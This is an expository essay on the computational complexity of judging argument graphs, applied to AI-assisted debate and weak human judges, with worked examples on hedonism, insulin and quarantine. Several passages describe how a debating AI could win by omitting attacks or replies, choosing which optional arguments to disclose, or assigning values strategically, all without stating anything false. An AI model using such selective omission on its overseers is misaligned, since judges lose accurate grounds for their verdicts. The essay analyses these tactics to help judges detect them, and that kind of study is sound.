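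A program called Nitpick found the model, and Benzmüller then proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that it has the required features, so the result doesn't depend on Nitpick. Anthropic's Claude helped with the formalisation, and Benzmüller reviewed every formal claim. Human review matters most for the definitions, because Isabelle would reject an invalid proof from Claude but accept a correct proof about the wrong definition.

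The refutation doesn't end the dispute. Benzmüller also proves that, if positive properties form an ultrafilter in every world, modal collapse is equivalent to rigidity, the condition that a positive property is necessarily positive. The model violates rigidity, since the individual has some properties in only one of the worlds. Odifreddi and Gomes could reply that they meant to include rigidity in the structure. They also set possibility and necessity aside in much of their analysis, and Benzmüller objects that the resulting theory may no longer be Gödel's. Isabelle can't settle that objection because it concerns what Gödel meant.

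Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument has five axioms and three definitions. A judge who trusts the proof checker has to assess only these, however long the proof is. But each needs careful reading, because one missing clause in the definition of essence made Gödel's original axioms inconsistent.

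## Shapes of debate that are easy to judge, and the effect of disputed values

The hardness results so far allow argument graphs of any shape. Many debates have a simpler shape, and in some of these a judge can answer the main questions without a certificate. In those debates, the gap between producing and judging closes because finding a position becomes about as easy as checking one.

### Cycles

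A cycle is a chain of attacks that leads back to the argument where it began. If a graph has no cycles, at least one argument has no attackers, and a judge can start there and settle every other argument after its attackers. Every argument either belongs to the grounded extension or is attacked by an argument in it. The grounded extension is therefore also the only complete, preferred and stable extension, so cautious and bold judges reach the same verdicts.

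Odd cycles cause less trouble than even ones. Suppose *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *a*. Defending *a* against *c* requires *b*, which *a* attacks, so nobody can hold *a*. The same goes for *b* and *c*. The ring of four described earlier, by contrast, has two rival positions. Dvořák and Dunne note that a graph with two different complete extensions must contain an even cycle. So without even cycles, the grounded extension is again the only preferred extension, although it may leave some arguments undecided. Stage semantics, which doesn't require admissibility, stays as hard as before.

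Forbidding odd cycles helps less. It makes every preferred extension stable, which lowers the complexity of deciding whether all of them contain a given argument from Π₂ᴾ to coNP. (The self-attacking argument that made this question harder in the debate about *y* and *z* was an odd cycle of length one.) But deciding whether anybody can defend an argument is still NP-complete, because the only cycles in the debates made from logical formulas are even ones, in which a variable and its negation attack each other.

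### Two camps

A graph is bipartite if its arguments divide into two camps and every attack crosses from one camp to the other. The original experience-machine graph is bipartite, with *h*, *b* and *u* in one camp and *m*, *r* and *v* in the other.

Dunne's *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints* gives an efficient way to find every argument that each camp can defend. The judge starts with all the arguments in one camp and removes those that the camp can't defend. Each removal may leave other arguments without a defender, so the judge repeats the step until nothing changes. In the hedonist's camp, the judge removes *b* because nothing in that camp attacks *r*. The other two stay because *u* attacks both *m* and *v*. The judge removes nothing from the critic's camp. This procedure shows that *h*, *u*, *m*, *r* and *v* are defensible and that *b*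 isn't. For general graphs, no short certificate is known for showing that an argument is indefensible.

Consensus is also easy to check in a bipartite graph, because an argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when none of its attackers is defensible.

It is harder to judge whether a compromise is possible. Dunne proves that deciding whether one defensible position can contain two given arguments is NP-complete, even in bipartite graphs. The hard cases involve one argument from each camp, because all the defensible arguments within a camp can be held together. So in a large two-sided debate about hedonism, a judge could quickly learn what each side can defend, but might need a long search to learn whether a hedonist could accept a particular argument of the critics. An AI that found such a position could present it as a certificate.

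The method also depends on the debate having only two camps. If utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all attack one another, the graph has three camps, and Dvořák and Dunne report that graphs with three or more camps are as hard to judge as graphs in general. Even one argument can prevent a division into two camps. Both *u* and *v* attack *w*, the charge that ethicists use intuitions selectively, and since *u* and *v* are in opposite camps, *w* fits into neither.

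### Objections that work both ways

In a symmetric graph, every attack is mutual. If no argument attacks itself, any conflict-free set is admissible, because each member attacks its own attackers. Every argument is then defensible, and only those without attackers belong to every preferred extension, so a judge just has to check whether an argument has attackers.

This makes judging easy, but only because the test becomes nearly worthless. Philosophers often answer an objection by using the disputed view to attack it. A hedonist might answer *m* by saying that people who refuse the machine are making a mistake, since pleasure is the only good. If we let every argument attack its attackers in this way, even *b* becomes defensible, because it now attacks *r*, and the graph no longer excludes anything. Somebody has to decide whether such a reply is legitimate or merely restates the disputed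 view.

Allowing self-attacking arguments makes symmetric graphs as hard to evaluate as general graphs under stable, semi-stable and stage semantics.

### Removing the arguments that cause the trouble

A debate with a few cycles may still be manageable. Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation*, use what they call a backdoor, a set of arguments whose removal leaves a graph of an easy kind. Suppose removing *k* arguments leaves no cycles. The judge puts those arguments back and tries every way of labelling them in, out or undecided, which gives 3ᵏ combinations. For each combination, three rules settle the rest of the graph:

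- An argument is out if at least one attacker is in.
- It is in if all its attackers are out.
- It is undecided if no attacker is in and at least one is undecided, once all its attackers have labels.

In the experience-machine graph, the only cycle is the standoff between *u* and *v*, so removing *u* is enough. That leaves three cases.

| Label tried for *u* | *v* | *r* | *b* | *m* | *h* | Arguments that are in |
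|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Out | In | Out | Out | In | {*r*, *u*, *h*} |
| Out | In | In | Out | In | Out | {*r*, *v*, *m*} |
| Undecided | Undecided | In | Out | Undecided | Undecided | {*r*} |

These are the three complete extensions found earlier. The judge still has to check each result, because a label may be impossible to justify. Ordyniak and Szeider give an example with five arguments, two of which form the backdoor, and the nine combinations yield only two complete extensions. One of the failed combinations accepts both backdoor arguments even though one attacks the other.

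A backdoor of 10 arguments gives 59,049 combinations, and one of 20 gives about 3.5 billion. The number of other arguments matters much less, because it affects only the time for each pass through the graph. A debate with 1,000 arguments and a backdoor of 10 is therefore easier for this method than a debate with 60 arguments and a backdoor of 20.

Finding a smallest backdoor is NP-hard in general, but an AI can supply one, and the judge can quickly check that removing it leaves no cycles. A backdoor helps the judge more than a single defensible position does, because the method finds every complete extension, including all preferred, stable and semi-stable ones. The judge can therefore confirm that nobody can defend an argument, or that every preferred extension contains it, without trusting the AI or reading a long proof. The backdoor may also help a human reader by identifying a small set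 of disputes, such as the one about intuitions, that together determine everything else.

The method doesn't extend to all the easy shapes. Ordyniak and Szeider prove that deciding whether an argument is defensible is already NP-hard for graphs that are one argument away from being bipartite. For example, a formula in which each clause contains only plain variables or only negated ones produces a debate that is bipartite except for φ, the argument that the whole formula is true. Clause arguments from both sides attack φ, and deciding whether φ is defensible means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. The problem is also NP-hard for graphs that are one argument away from being symmetric.

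### Debates that are almost trees

Another measure, treewidth, describes how closely a graph resembles a tree, ignoring the direction of attacks. To compute it, we arrange overlapping groups of arguments in a tree. Each argument must appear in some group, any two arguments joined by an attack must share a group, and the groups containing a given argument must be connected in the tree. The width is the size of the largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. For the experience machine, the groups {*r*, *b*}, {*b*, *m*}, {*m*, *h*}, {*m*, *u*} and {*u*, *v*} meet these conditions, so the treewidth is 1.

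Low treewidth lets a program work through the debate group by group and store only how each group connects to the next. *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (Lampis, Mengel and Mitsou, 2018) gives methods whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph when the treewidth *k* is fixed. The time is exponential in *k* for deciding whether an argument is defensible, and doubly exponential in *k* for deciding whether every preferred extension contains it. Ignoring constants, a treewidth of 5 multiplies the running time by 2⁵ = 32 for the first question and by 2^(2⁵) = 2³², over four billion, for the second.

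Backdoors and treewidth help with different debates. Twenty unconnected standoffs like the one between *u* and *v* need a backdoor of 20 arguments, but their treewidth is only 1. If each argument can attack any number of earlier ones but no later ones, the graph has no cycles and so needs no backdoor, but its treewidth can be arbitrarily high.

### What real debates look like

Ordyniak and Szeider think that a graph from a real application is unlikely to match any of the easy shapes exactly but might be close to one. They offer no data for this. Online discussions seem to support the stronger claim that some real graphs do match an easy shape exactly. A comment can reply only to earlier comments, so a graph of replies never contains a cycle. Argument maps that place each objection beneath its target, as on the debate website Kialo, also have no cycles.

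However, the missing cycles may come from the format. Suppose somebody posts *u*, that intuitions about far-fetched cases are not evidence, and somebody replies with *v*, that ethics can't do without them. The thread records an attack from *v* on *u* but none in the other direction. The grounded extension is then {*r*, *v*, *m*}, and hedonism loses. If *v* comes first and *u* is the reply, the grounded extension is {*r*, *u*, *h*}, and hedonism wins. Both threads contain the same arguments, but the verdict depends on which of *u* and *v* was posted last. An AI could therefore win by leaving out one attack, so a judge who receives an acyclic graph from an AI should ask whether any of the attacks ought to be mutual.

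The best evidence on computing time comes from ICCMA, the competition for argumentation programs. Apostolakis and colleagues report that the 2025 edition used 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments. Programs had 20 minutes per question, and a failure counted as 2,400 seconds. The best program averaged 88 seconds when deciding whether an argument is in some complete extension, so it failed at most 11 times. The best average for deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension was 127 seconds, which means at most 17 failures.

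Many of those questions had easy answers. In a separate track for programs that may make mistakes, harper++, which looks only at the grounded extension, correctly answered 304 of the questions about preferred extensions, two fewer than the winner. Kuhlmann and Thimm (2025), in *The KWT Benchmark Generator for ICCMA 2025*, explain that in an earlier set of benchmarks most arguments belonging to every preferred extension were also in the grounded extension. To make harder tests, they had to build graphs that block the shortcuts. Their generator makes the grounded extension empty, gives different preferred extensions different ways of defending the same argument, and adds a self-attacking argument so that no stable extension exists.

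Apostolakis and colleagues also describe a set of structured debates whose generator imitates a real application. These debates turned out to be computationally simple for the competition's questions, but the application was outside philosophy and was meant to answer different questions.

### Whether the worst case matters for fifty arguments

Computational hardness is largely irrelevant to a debate of 50 arguments. Before the 2023 competition, the organisers tested programs on random graphs of 10 to 50 arguments, checking the answers against a reference program that listed every extension of each graph. Even an AI that deliberately hid a logical formula in a 50-argument debate would have room for only about 15 variables and 19 clauses, and a computer can try all 32,768 assignments almost instantly.

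Drawing the graph takes far more work. Fifty arguments form 2,450 ordered pairs, and for each pair somebody has to decide whether the first argument attacks the second. At a minute per pair, that is about 41 hours. Most pairs will be obviously unrelated, but judging some of the others means settling questions that philosophers argue about, such as whether status quo bias defeats the experience machine argument.

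But an AI may not stop at 50 arguments. It can easily write thousands, and Kuhlmann and Thimm's work shows that people can construct hard graphs when they try. A judge could refuse any large debate that comes without a small backdoor or an arrangement of low treewidth. This rule would protect the judge from deliberate obscurity, but it would also turn away some honest debates that happen to be tangled.

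### When people rank values differently

Moral disagreements may persist even when everyone accepts the same arguments. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, give the example of income tax. Raising it promotes equality, and lowering it promotes enterprise. Most people would grant both points, and which one prevails depends on how much they care about each value.

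In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon adds values to argument graphs to represent disagreement over values. Each argument promotes one value, and an audience is a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, and succeeds otherwise.

A successful attack never goes from a lower value to a higher one, so all the arguments in a cycle of successful attacks would have to promote the same value. The framework forbids such cycles, so none can remain for any audience. Each audience therefore has exactly one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension, and a program can compute it in one quick pass. Ranking the values makes the debate easier to judge, provided the judge knows their own ranking.

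Dunne and Bench-Capon apply this to a case from the literature on legal reasoning. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. Carla is diabetic too. The debate has four arguments:

- *A*: Hal shouldn't take the insulin, because that may endanger Carla's life.
- *B*: He may take it, because otherwise he will certainly die.
- *C*: He must not take it, because it is Carla's property.
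- *D*: He must replace it once the emergency is over.

*B* attacks *A* and *D*, *C* attacks *B*, and *D* attacks *C*. Without values, *B*, *D* and *C* form a cycle of three, and none of the four arguments can be defended. Suppose *A* and *B* promote life, while *C* and *D* promote property. An audience that ranks life first dismisses *C*'s attack on *B* and accepts {*B*, *C*}. Carla's property rights still count, but Hal's need outweighs them. An audience that ranks property first dismisses *B*'s attack on *D* and accepts {*B*, *D*}, since replacing the insulin respects the property claim. Both audiences let Hal take the insulin, and neither accepts *A*.

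The framework bans cycles among arguments that promote the same value, so it cannot represent some disputes. The standoff between *u* and *v* is a dispute about what counts as evidence. If both arguments promote truth, the framework excludes their standoff, and giving them different values just to break the tie would misdescribe the disagreement.

### Why trees become hard

A judge who doesn't want to impose a ranking of values faces two harder questions. Deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, but an AI can present a ranking as a certificate, and the judge can then compute what an audience with that ranking accepts. Deciding whether every audience accepts the argument is coNP-complete, and here a single ranking can serve only as a counterexample, showing that some audience doesn't accept it.

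Ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) describes checking that many as impractical, but a program that tests a million per second would finish in about four seconds. With 20 values, the same program would need about 77,000 years.

A tree-shaped debate without values is easy to judge, because its graph is bipartite and has treewidth 1. Dunne proves that with values, both questions about audiences are as hard on trees as they are in general, even if no argument has more than two attackers. A small example about public health shows how values cause this difficulty. It starts with the first four arguments in this table.

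| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city should quarantine travellers who have symptoms. | Safety | |
| 2 | Travellers would hide their symptoms, and the disease would spread. | Safety | 1 |
| 3 | Compulsory medical checks would find them. | Safety | 2 |
| 4 | Nobody should have to submit to such checks. | Privacy | 3 |
| 5 | Phone records show that people leave quarantine, so it doesn't work. | Safety | 1 |
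| 6 | The city may not act on records that people never agreed to share. | Privacy | 5 |
| 7 | It may do so when lives are at stake. | Safety | 6 |

If values are ignored, argument 4 defeats argument 3, so argument 2 stands and the case for quarantine fails. With values, the outcome depends on the audience. If it ranks safety above privacy, the attack on argument 3 fails, so argument 3 defeats argument 2 and the audience accepts quarantine. If it ranks privacy higher, it rejects quarantine.

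The last three arguments add a second branch. By itself, this branch favours quarantine only if privacy ranks higher, because argument 6 survives the attack from 7 and defeats the objection about phone records only under that ranking. So each objection to quarantine has an answer that some audience accepts, but no audience accepts both answers. The two branches meet only at argument 1, but they depend on the same ranking.

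When the arguments in a debate form a tree and have no values attached, a judge can settle each branch separately and combine the results. This doesn't work if branches share values, because the ranking of those values affects all of them. Dunne's proof uses this effect to encode logical formulas. It gives each variable two values, and the higher-ranked one determines whether the variable counts as true in every branch where it appears.

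The restrictions that restore efficiency also concern how arguments share values. Dunne shows that the problems stay hard on trees even if at most three arguments share each value. Kim and colleagues prove that they become easy on trees and other bipartite graphs if at most two arguments share each value. They also prove that this limit doesn't help for graphs in general, which refutes one of Dunne's conjectures. Their more flexible test adds a link between any two arguments that share a value. If the resulting graph has low treewidth, both questions about audiences are easy.

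### Agreement across audiences

Some arguments are accepted however an audience ranks the values. Kim and colleagues describe a city development project with two arguments each about sustainability, economics and traffic. One traffic argument, *e*, is attacked only by the sustainability argument *a*, and all six possible audiences accept *e*. Because of the rest of the graph, an audience accepts *a* only if it ranks traffic above economics and economics above sustainability. Such an audience ranks traffic above sustainability, so it dismisses *a*'s attack on *e*. An AI that noticed such a pattern could explain it in a few sentences, but no known short certificate covers every case of the coNP question.

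When audiences disagree, a judge may want to know which comparison of values causes the disagreement. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordering of two values critical for an argument if some audience with that ordering accepts the argument and no audience with the reverse ordering does. In the four-argument version of the quarantine debate, ranking safety above privacy is critical for quarantine. Deciding whether an ordering is critical is DP-complete in general. An AI can show that some audience with the ordering accepts the argument by presenting that audience's ranking of values, but the claim that no audience with the reverse ordering accepts it covers every ranking with that reverse ordering.

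All these results assume that each argument has already been assigned a value, and assigning values requires judgement too. Suppose somebody defends argument 4 by saying that compulsory checks frighten sick people away from doctors, and so lists it under safety. Its attack on 3 then succeeds for every audience, and nobody accepts quarantine even in the four-argument version. An AI that assigns the values can therefore turn a conclusion that some audiences accept into one that none do, without adding an argument or changing which arguments attack which.

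## Debates with missing or endless arguments

The results so far assume that the judge can see the whole graph. Let *q* be the earlier argument that people's answers about imaginary machines are no evidence of what they would do. If an AI adds *q* as an attack on *r* and nobody lists a reply, *b* becomes defensible. The verdict on hedonism also changes, because *b* defeats *m* and *h* then belongs to every preferred extension. Since *h* also belongs to the grounded extension, even the most cautious judge now accepts hedonism.

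Someone might reply to *q* by pointing out that such answers have predicted real choices in other areas. With that reply in the graph, *r* stands again and *h* is as contested as before. An AI that knows the reply can therefore get hedonism accepted by leaving the reply out, without saying anything false about the arguments it lists.

### What omissions can do

An AI can also change the verdict by leaving out an argument. The table shows what happens if it omits one of the original six.

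| Argument left out | Preferred extensions | Hedonism (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *m*} | Contested |
| *b* | {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *m*} | Contested |
| *r* | {*b*, *u*, *h*}, {*b*, *v*, *h*} | Accepted in all |
| *v* | {*r*, *u*, *h*} | Accepted in all |
| *m* | {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *h*} | Accepted in all |
| *u* | {*r*, *v*, *m*} | Rejected |

Most readers would notice that *m* was missing, since the debate is about the experience machine. Fewer would miss *r*, which reports an experiment.

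Anyone who knows a missing argument can prove the omission by presenting it. But no certificate of the kind described so far can prove that nothing is missing, because such certificates cover only the arguments in the graph.

Researchers have also studied enforcement, the problem of finding the fewest changes to a graph that would make a chosen set of arguments part of an extension. Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe note in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that in most versions of the problem, some set of changes always works. An AI that can change the graph freely can therefore get almost any position accepted if it makes enough changes.

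### Arguments that may or may not exist

A judge who suspects that particular arguments or attacks are missing or wrong can mark them as uncertain. The result is an incomplete argument graph, which contains definite and uncertain arguments and attacks. A completion is an ordinary graph that keeps everything definite and either includes or excludes each uncertain item.

Suppose the judge is unsure whether *q* belongs in the debate. The judge is also unsure whether *u* attacks *v*, since intuitions could be worthless as evidence even if ethics can't do without them. These two uncertainties give four completions.

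| Is *q* included? | Does *u* attack *v*? | Preferred extensions | Hedonism (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | {*r*, *u*, *h*}, {*r*, *v*, *m*} | Contested |
| No | No | {*r*, *v*, *m*} | Rejected |
| Yes | Yes | {*q*, *b*, *u*, *h*}, {*q*, *b*, *v*, *h*} | Accepted in all |
| Yes | No | {*q*, *b*, *v*, *h*} | Accepted in all |

An argument possibly has a status if it has that status in at least one completion, and necessarily has it if it has that status in every completion. Hedonism is possibly skeptically accepted, because it is skeptically accepted in the last two rows, but it isn't even necessarily credulously accepted, because it isn't credulously accepted in the second row. Somebody can defend the argument *v* in all four completions, so it is necessarily credulously accepted.

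Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues classify all these problems in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*. Each entry in the table below gives the class for which the problem is complete, and "trivial" means the answer is always no.

| Semantics | Credulous | Possible credulous | Necessary credulous | Skeptical | Possible skeptical | Necessary skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
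| Admissible | NP | NP | Π₂ᴾ | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial |
| Stable | NP | NP | Π₂ᴾ | coNP | Σ₂ᴾ | coNP |
| Complete | NP | NP | Π₂ᴾ | P | NP | coNP |
| Grounded | P | NP | coNP | P | NP | coNP |
| Preferred | NP | NP | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ |

Whether uncertainty makes a problem harder depends mostly on the order of "exists" and "for all". An argument is possibly credulously accepted if some completion has an extension containing it. An AI can supply the completion and the extension together, so the two searches merge into one and the problem stays in NP. Under stable or preferred semantics, an argument is necessarily skeptically accepted if it is in every extension of every completion, and these two "for all" conditions merge in the same way.

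Problems that mix "some" and "every" go up a level in the hierarchy. Necessary credulous acceptance requires every completion to have a position that defends the argument, and different completions may need different positions. Possible skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics requires some completion in which the argument is skeptically accepted. Deciding this for one completion is already a for-all-exists question, so adding the choice of completion takes the problem to the third level.

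Grounded semantics loses its main advantage, which is that acceptance can be decided in polynomial time. An ordinary graph has only one grounded extension, so deciding acceptance requires no search over extensions. An incomplete graph adds a search over its possible completions, which raises the problem from P to NP or coNP. Skeptical acceptance under complete semantics is the same problem, so it becomes harder too. If a judge also requires that a stable extension exist, so that arguments aren't trivially accepted when there is none, necessary skeptical acceptance rises from DP to Π₂ᴾ.

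An AI that chooses which optional arguments to disclose to a cautious judge needs a completion whose grounded extension contains its conclusion, which is a question of possible acceptance. A judge who wants a verdict that no selection could overturn needs to check necessary acceptance. Both tasks are hard in general, but 20 optional items give only about a million completions, and a program can compute the grounded extension of each one quickly. So in a small debate, complexity does little to stop the AI from finding a favorable selection or the judge from checking every selection.

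### Finding out which gaps matter

An AI can make the judge's work much easier by presenting one position that remains acceptable in every completion. Xiong and Zhang (2025) report in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* that checking this is efficient under admissible, stable, complete and grounded semantics, and coNP-complete under preferred semantics. To check whether a set of definite arguments is admissible in every completion, the judge can assume the worst case, in which every doubtful attack on the set or within it exists and every doubtful counterattack by the set does not. If the set is admissible in that case, it is admissible in all completions. The set {*v*} passes this test in the example because its counterattack on *u* is certain.

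When the verdict varies, the judge needs to know which uncertain items to investigate. A verdict is stable, in a sense unrelated to stable extensions, if it is the same in every completion. An uncertain item is relevant if there is at least one way of settling the others that leaves the verdict depending on it. In the example, *q* alone settles whether *h* belongs to every preferred extension, so the doubt about *u* and *v* is irrelevant to that question. If the judge asks only whether anybody can defend hedonism, the doubt about *u* and *v* matters, but only if *q* is out. A judge who starts with *q* and decides to include it therefore doesn't need to investigate *u* or *v*.

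Identifying the relevant items can be computationally hard. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), under grounded semantics it is coNP-complete to decide whether an argument is accepted in every completion, and NP-complete to decide whether an uncertain item is relevant to its acceptance. These questions are easier for a given set of arguments. Xiong and Zhang show that under admissible, stable and complete semantics, a program can efficiently decide whether an item is relevant to whether the set is an extension. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, extends the notions of acceptance in every completion and relevance to arguments with premises and rules.

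All of this requires a list of what might be missing. One could get such a list by asking several AIs for their own graphs of the debate and merging them. Baumeister and colleagues describe this kind of merger, where an item is definite if it occurs in every graph and uncertain otherwise. This would expose one AI's omission of *r* if the others included it, but not an omission they all made, and AIs with similar training may well omit the same things.

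A more suspicious judge could allow for objections that nobody has thought of by giving every argument an uncertain, anonymous attacker with no reply. But then no argument is necessarily accepted, because in some completion its anonymous attacker defeats it. Every argument that doesn't attack itself is also possibly accepted, because in some completion anonymous attackers defeat all its opponents. The graph is then useless, so a judge needs some view about which objections could plausibly exist.

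### Debates that never end

A list of possible objections may be endless. Suppose two sceptics take turns objecting that the other's last argument rests on an unjustified assumption. Number the arguments 0, 1, 2, ..., so that each attacks the one before it. Argument 0 is accepted if the exchange stops at an even number and rejected if it stops at an odd number. If the exchange never stops, every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. The even-numbered arguments then form one stable extension and the odd-numbered ones form another. Every finite part of the debate gives a definite verdict on argument 0, but the judge cannot infer anything about the whole debate from these verdicts.

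In *On Computational Problems for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, Andrews and San Mauro (2024) argue that infinite graphs are worth studying because new information can always challenge an argument, which makes any fixed limit on the number of arguments somewhat artificial. Infinite graphs can also arise when a finite set of rules, in a system such as ASPIC+, generates infinitely many arguments.

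Andrews and San Mauro consider graphs in which a program can tell, for any two arguments, whether the first attacks the second. Any further difficulty then comes from the question and not from the graph. They use two classes from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all:

- Σ₁¹ contains questions of the form "is there a set of numbers, possibly infinite, with this property?", where testing the property involves searching only through individual numbers.
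- Π₁¹ contains the opposite questions, which ask whether every set of numbers has such a property.

For infinite argumentation graphs, credulous acceptance under admissible, complete and stable semantics is Σ₁¹-complete, and skeptical acceptance under stable semantics is Π₁¹-complete. These classes are the infinite counterparts of NP and coNP, and their complete problems are far harder than the halting problem. Even the acceptance problem for a single infinite graph can be this hard. This can't happen with a finite graph, because someone could compute all the answers once and store them in a table.

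Computing a defensible position can be even harder than these classes suggest. A set is hyperarithmetical if a program could compute it with the help of an oracle from a certain series. The first oracle solves the halting problem, the next solves it for programs that use the first, and so on. The series may continue past infinitely many steps. Andrews and San Mauro show that some graphs have as many non-empty admissible sets as there are real numbers, but none that is hyperarithmetical, so no program could compute any of these defensible positions even with such an oracle. If a graph has at least one non-empty admissible set but only countably many, so that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then at least one is hyperarithmetical.

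The cautious standard, the grounded extension, is also hard to check in infinite debates. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) proves that deciding whether an argument is in this extension is Π₁¹-complete. In a finite graph, the procedure for building the extension soon ends. But if an argument has infinitely many attackers and the procedure refutes them one per round, it can accept the argument only after infinitely many rounds, and it may have to do so before it can accept others. The paper proves that the rounds may have to continue beyond the first infinitely many, up to the first stage that no program can describe, but no further.

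### When each argument has finitely many attackers

Andrews and San Mauro (2025) show in *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)* that the main questions fall into two much lower complexity classes, Σ₁⁰ and Π₁⁰, if each argument has only finitely many attackers and a program can list them all. A finite search will eventually confirm every "yes" answer to a Σ₁⁰ question, such as whether a program halts, and every "no" answer to a Π₁⁰ question.

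| Question | Finite graph | Infinite graph, finitely many attackers each | Infinite graph in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anybody defend the argument? | NP | Π₁⁰ | Σ₁¹ |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP | Σ₁⁰ | Π₁¹ |
| Is it in the grounded extension? | P | Σ₁⁰ | Π₁¹ |

In a finite debate, an AI can show that a view is defensible by presenting a position, but it may have no short proof that a view is indefensible. This is reversed for the endless debates in the first row, where an indefensible view can always be proved indefensible in finitely many steps. Defending a view requires answering each of its attackers, and there are only finitely many ways to do so. Each answer may need a defence in turn, again with finitely many options. If every line of defence fails somewhere, the whole tree of options is finite, and a search will eventually exhaust it.

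A true claim that somebody *can* defend the view may have no proof that a judge can check, because the defence may be infinite. The judge can check a finite defence as before. But in the chain of sceptics, defending argument 0 requires argument 2, which requires argument 4, and so on, so a search that follows the arguments one by one would never end. A person can see the pattern, state the rule "accept the even-numbered arguments", and prove that it works. Proofs like this settle many cases, but no system of checkable proofs covers them all. If one did, a program could always get an answer by searching through the proofs and the failed defences at the same time, and no program can do this.

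Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, show that credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is Π₁⁰-complete, as it is for admissible sets. For skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, they show only that the problem is in Π₁¹, and its exact level is still open.

When no finite search settles a question, a program can sometimes still give provisional answers that are eventually right. Andrews and San Mauro point out that for a Σ₁⁰ question, a program can output "no" until it finds evidence and then switch permanently to "yes". A judge who sees "no" never knows whether the answer will change. If the judge counts only infinite stable extensions, so that a solipsist's denial of every other argument doesn't count as a position by itself, a program for credulous acceptance can produce only a series of guesses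 that returns to "yes" infinitely often if the answer is yes and eventually stays at "no" if it isn't. For the Σ₁¹-complete questions about general infinite graphs, no series of finite computations approximates the answer in any such way.

It matters that a program can list *all* the attackers. Andrews and San Mauro describe a graph in which argument number *n* has an attacker exactly when the *n*th program halts. No argument has more than one attacker, and anyone can check whether one given argument attacks another, but no program can determine which arguments have an attacker. Similarly, a judge who can recognise a good objection when shown one may be unable to tell whether one exists.

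Whether a philosophical thesis has finitely many attackers depends on how we count them. Someone could object to hedonism with an experience machine that runs for one year, another that runs for two years, and so on without end. It is sensible to treat these as one objection, because the same replies work against all of them. But replies sometimes depend on the details, and somebody has to judge when they do.

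### Graphs that nobody has written out

Even a finite debate may be too large to write down. A debate is explicit if the judge has the full list of arguments and attacks, and implicit if it is given as a short set of rules that generates them.

Chess, for example, can be represented as a graph that contains, for each position, the argument that the player to move will lose. If a move leads from one position to another, the argument for the second attacks the argument for the first, because the player would choose that move if it left the opponent losing. Leaving aside stalemate and special rules about draws, the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments for positions in which the player to move loses against best play, and the arguments for drawn positions are undecided. Given the whole graph, a program could therefore find the winner in time polynomial in the graph's size. But the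 number of possible positions grows exponentially with the board, so deciding who wins on boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, and the graph becomes too large for anyone to store.

A debate with a short description can be easier than this. In the earlier ASPIC+ example, 40 rules generated over a million arguments, but many of them shared the same few steps, so a program could work on the rules directly.

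There is good reason to think that philosophy resembles the explicit case, because the same arguments keep recurring. The argument *u*, that intuitions about far-fetched cases are no evidence, is a reply to the experience machine, the trolley problem and many other thought experiments, and someone who has judged it once can reuse most of that work. If every argument in a debate has three possible replies and the exchange lasts ten rounds, the tree of exchanges has 88,573 points. But the graph has at most 50 points if all the arguments come from a stock of 50, however long the debate lasts.

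However, perhaps only the *types* of move repeat. Chess has six kinds of piece and very few rules, yet its positions hardly ever recur once a game is well under way. Philosophers likewise keep using counterexamples, but each new definition of knowledge after Gettier needed its own, and a reader had to judge each one afresh. What a speaker can say also depends on what they have already conceded. If a debate can involve 40 possible concessions, there are about a trillion combinations, and a reply that works after one combination may be unavailable after another. The comparison with chess weakens if nobody may withdraw a concession, because the debate must then run out of new ones. Deciding who wins a debate of limited length is a problem in PSPACE, so it is probably not EXPTIME-complete, though nobody has proved this. But philosophers do change their minds, and a debate that lets them withdraw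 concessions can return to earlier positions many times.

The explicit picture seems right for debates people have already had, since a survey article can usually list the main arguments about a thesis such as hedonism. It is less convincing when an AI can write new objections on request. A judge could test it by asking for batches of objections to one thesis and counting how many in each batch the existing replies already answer. If they answer nearly all of the thousandth batch, a finite graph is a fair model of that debate. If the share of unanswered objections stays high, a verdict based on the first thousand batches depends on where the AI happened to stop.

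## Two AIs arguing before a weaker judge

Some true claims about a debate have no known short certificate, such as the claim that nobody can defend a view or that every defensible position includes it. A common proposal is to let a second AI argue for the opposite answer. The judge then needs a reply only to the objection the opponent raises, rather than to every possible objection, and this works if the opponent chooses that objection well.

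### Disputes over a known graph

*Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2001) analyses a game of this kind for argument graphs. A proponent tries to build an admissible set around a view, and an opponent tries to prevent it. Each normally attacks the other's latest argument. If the opponent has no attack left on that argument, it may attack an earlier one. If the proponent has no answer, it must withdraw the whole defence and start again, and it can't reuse a set that has already failed.

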